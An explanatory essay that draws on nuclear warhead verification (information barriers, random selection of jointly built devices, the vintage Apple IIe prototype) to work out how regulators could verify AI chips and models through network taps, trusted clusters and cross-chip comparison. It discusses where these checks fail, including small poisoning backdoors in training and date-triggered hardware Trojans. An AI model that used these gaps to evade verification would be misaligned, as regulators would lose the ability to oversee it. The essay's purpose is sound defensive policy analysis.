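Inspectors can identify a warhead by its radiation, but the full measurements would reveal how much nuclear material it contains and how that material is arranged. Since the early 1990s, researchers have therefore worked on information barriers, which are equipment and procedures that keep the measurements inside a sealed system and show inspectors only the conclusion, usually as a red or green light. The system may check for an agreed attribute, such as more than a certain mass of plutonium, or compare the object's measurements with a template, which is a measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

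A joint American and British report published by the National Nuclear Security Administration (2017), the US agency in charge of nuclear weapons, defines what each side needs from such a system. The inspector needs authentication, the process of gaining confidence that the reading reflects the object's true state and that nobody has altered the equipment. The host needs certification, the process of assuring itself that the equipment is safe and will not reveal secrets.

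The two conflict because the barrier hides the data that would show the inspector whether the light is accurate. Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) describes how a host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room could make the light turn green whenever it liked. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, called such a feature a "hidden switch". Equipment with such a switch works correctly during testing but gives altered results in real use, so performance tests will not detect it. Tolk recommended buying parts and compilers anonymously to avoid items that an adversary has altered.

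### Building ten and opening five

Each side wants to be the last to examine the equipment in private. A host that went last could rig it, and an inspector who went last could add a transmitter. After the measurement, the host will not let the inspector take the equipment home, because it may still hold secret data. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, proposed a way round this:

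1. The two sides design the equipment together. Neither may include a "black box", meaning any part that the other does not fully understand.
2. The host examines several finished copies and certifies them all.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the measurement and one or more others to take home.
4. In its own laboratory, the inspector can run any test on those copies, including taking them apart.
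5. Both sides test the chosen copy at the host's site.
6. They use it to measure the warhead.

Suppose the host builds ten units that look identical and secretly rigs one. If the inspector dismantles five at random, the chance of finding the rigged one is one half. The host benefits only if the inspector leaves the rigged unit intact and then picks it from the remaining five for the measurement, which has a 10 per cent chance (½ × ⅕). Rigging more units makes the host's position worse. With three rigged, all five dismantled units would be clean only one time in twelve, and the host's chance of success would fall to 5 per cent.

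If the host rigged all ten devices, dismantling one would expose the flaw, provided that the inspector could recognise it. Otherwise, dismantling all ten would not help. Chip inspectors face the same problem when they suspect the designer.

*Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, warns that random selection is not a complete solution. The copy in the laboratory is evidence about the copy in use only if the two stay identical after the draw, and the copy in use remains in the host's building. The inspector therefore needs seals that show tampering and a continuous record of where each copy has been. The paper recommends building the equipment from small modules, which are cheaper to duplicate and easier to take home.

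The 2012 procedure also assumes that both countries are committed to the treaty. MacArthur and colleagues explicitly exclude the case in which one country is not, and a regulator that suspects a deliberate backdoor is in that situation.

Under START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, inspectors brought their own neutron detectors. Rules from the treaty's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission required them to hand over one of each item for the other side to buy or examine. The host could also partly disassemble the detectors the inspectors were going to use, as long as it did no damage.

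### A processor with 4,237 transistors

Even a jointly designed instrument contains processors, and a processor can have a hidden switch. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes an information barrier that avoids modern processors by using an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have photographed the chip and mapped its entire circuit, so an inspector could check every transistor. The chip also dates from the 1970s, so its makers could hardly have planted a backdoor aimed at an instrument that nobody had yet imagined.

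The prototype records 262,144 gamma rays, which would take two to three minutes in a typical inspection, and sorts them into twelve energy ranges. It then calculates

χ² = Σ (*Mᵢ* − *Tᵢ*)² ÷ *Tᵢ*,

where *Mᵢ* is the count from the object in range *i* and *Tᵢ* is the count in the template. A high total means that the object doesn't match. Kütt and Glaser used a radioactive cobalt source to represent a genuine warhead, and the same source with a little caesium added to represent a fake. They measured each 150 times, and the scores clearly separated the two.

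These were laboratory sources, not warheads. The cards that connect the detector to the computer also contain other parts that an inspector would have to check. Manufacturers still produce the 6502, so someone could alter a new one. Kütt and Glaser suggested examining the chips with X-ray microscopes or proving how old they are. They also wrote that almost thirty years of research had produced no widely accepted system.

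### What the joint exercises found

Britain and Norway began working on these problems together in 2007, in the first such project to pair a country that has nuclear weapons with one that does not. Their 2015 report, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, describes the battery-powered information barrier they built from ordinary commercial parts. The device checks whether the ratio of two kinds of plutonium is above an agreed threshold. The team tested it on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012, then improved the analysis and tested it again in 2014. They wrote the software in two programming languages to learn which version would be easier to authenticate. After eight years, the two governments still called the device a research tool and said several factors would make it challenging to use in the field.

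In a 2010 exercise, Norwegians playing inspectors visited a British nuclear weapons site. For security reasons, the British hosts did not provide plans of the building or discuss how the warhead containers were made. The inspectors could not work out whether anyone could secretly remove material, or whether the host could fool the radiation detector, and they left without a suitable inspection strategy. The hosts had no violation to hide, so a regulator should expect some secrecy from honest developers too, and a refusal to show something is only weak evidence of guilt.

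Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that verification must give inspectors high confidence no matter how little the two sides trust each other. This standard is stricter than the one the American government applied to TikTok, when it said it would sign a security agreement only with a company it already trusted to some degree.

The United States and Britain ran a more realistic exercise in 2011, dismantling a mock warhead that contained real nuclear material. The National Nuclear Security Administration reported that the exercise exposed the conflict between authentication and certification. According to a Los Alamos paper quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, the inspectors did not expect to have to justify their checks. The hosts expected an equal say, partly because a botched check could wrongly suggest that they had broken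 the treaty. The inspectors found this intrusive, and when they rebuffed the hosts, the hosts began to doubt their sincerity. The United States and Britain are close allies that can legally share nuclear secrets, so American and Chinese teams should expect more friction. The Americans and British later began work on a radiation monitor, designing it together from the start so that both could approve it.

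### Network taps and jointly secured clusters

With AI, the developer is the host and the regulator is the inspector. A regulator that owns its chips and has a model's weights can test both in its own building and doesn't need shared equipment. Shared equipment is useful when the developer keeps the weights, the training data or the data centre to itself.

Baker and colleagues propose network taps, devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between machines in a data centre. Analysts would compare the sample with what the developer's declared work should produce. The taps are meant to catch large amounts of undeclared computing. They would be much less useful against a small backdoor, because adding 250 poisoned documents to a training run would hardly change the traffic.

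Taps also present engineering problems. Capturing all the data passing between AI chips would require redesigning or modifying the hardware that connects them, which is often proprietary. Taps placed further from the chips would capture less. If the data is encrypted, the analysts need the key. Precise checks might require a device for every chip, and Nvidia alone was expected to ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024.

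Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the proposal to put a trusted processor between an AI chip and the outside world, are closely related to taps. Some versions could also stop a chip from doing prohibited work. A buyer that fears a remote shutdown would see the danger in this. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

Their proposal for small "trusted clusters" is more useful to a regulator that wants to test a secret model. The regulator provides, secures and operates the computers, so it can trust the results. The developer, or someone it trusts, controls the room around them. That party blocks radio signals, supervises the operators, checks what they take out of the room, and limits how much information leaves.

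A developer that would not load its best model into a foreign chip's protected environment might accept a guarded cluster, because walls and guards, rather than the chip, would keep the model secret. Limiting the output also helps protect the model, since a thousand pass-or-fail results can carry at most 1,000 bits, while the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 32 billion bits even when compressed to 4 bits each.

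The same limit restricts the regulator. If a scanner inside the cluster found a suspicious phrase, a pass-or-fail rule would keep the regulator from seeing it. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on what information may leave the room after an alarm.

### Running the same work on rival chips

A regulator that distrusts Nvidia can't rely on a cluster made only of Nvidia chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer convert its code to run on the regulator's hardware, and that the regulator compare the results of running the same tasks on several kinds of chip. If an Nvidia chip and a Huawei chip give the same answer, a hidden function that corrupted the answer would have to be in both. A faulty chip could still make errors small enough to pass as rounding differences, unless the calculation is exactly repeatable.

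The regulator could also simulate the suspect chip in software. One expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that this would take roughly 10,000 times as much computation as running the chip itself, so simulating one second of the chip's work would take nearly three hours on equivalent hardware.

The comparison is more trustworthy the more independent the suppliers are. Nvidia and AMD are both American and both use TSMC's factories, so one government order or tampering at one factory could affect both. It is better to use one American chip and one Chinese chip.

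Agreement between two chips is evidence only about the calculations compared. A Trojan set to activate on a date in 2030 would pass every comparison before then, so the regulator has to keep checking. If a Trojan corrupted 300 of a ministry's jobs and the regulator repeated a random 1 per cent of all the jobs, it would have a 95 per cent chance of repeating at least one corrupted job (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), but the ministry might already have used many of the bad results. The comparison also can't detect a backdoor in a model's weights, because the model would misbehave in the same way on both chips.

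### What has been built

| Equipment | Stage, with the date of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Protected computing on Nvidia chips | On sale (2026) |
| Confidential tests of AI models on that hardware | Pilot with small models |
| Software that reproduces Nvidia's arithmetic on an ordinary processor | Research results (2026) |
| Jointly built or vintage information barriers | Prototypes for checking warheads, not AI (2015 and 2019) |
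| Network taps vetted by both sides | Proposed; suitable devices still to be designed or identified (July 2025) |
| Jointly secured clusters | Proposed; still to be built (July 2025) |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Proposed (2025) |

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is complexity. An H100 has about 19 million times as many transistors as a 6502. The 6502 can address only 65,536 bytes of memory, while a compressed 8-billion-parameter model needs about 4 billion bytes. Baker and colleagues reply that the inspection equipment can be separate from the AI chip and much simpler. This works for a device that only copies data or measures electricity use. The computers that analyse the data are much more complex, and Baker and colleagues concede that fully scanning them and disclosing their designs would be harder.

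One side could also use joint work to plant a flaw in the inspection equipment. A tap, for example, might contain a hidden function for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple, published design and watch the devices being made. The two sides would also scan the finished devices, take a random sample apart, and physically limit what the devices can transmit.

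A suspected developer that helps design the inspection equipment also learns how the inspection works. The regulator can still keep its test questions secret. If the developer fears that the questions are designed to extract its secrets, it can limit how much information the answers contain.

Trade secrets are the hardest problem to judge from the nuclear record. Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that preparation could reduce secrecy concerns to a level that governments have managed before. The United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker also found no known major failures in the strongest verification systems. But the American and Soviet inspections relied mostly on simple measurements. Checking a warhead without revealing its design is more like checking an AI system's secret weights,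 and researchers have struggled to build warhead-checking equipment that both sides accept.

Baker recommends starting with a limited verification system and expanding it later, because the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. A developer could begin by putting an older model in a shared cluster, since its theft would do far less damage than that of the newest one.
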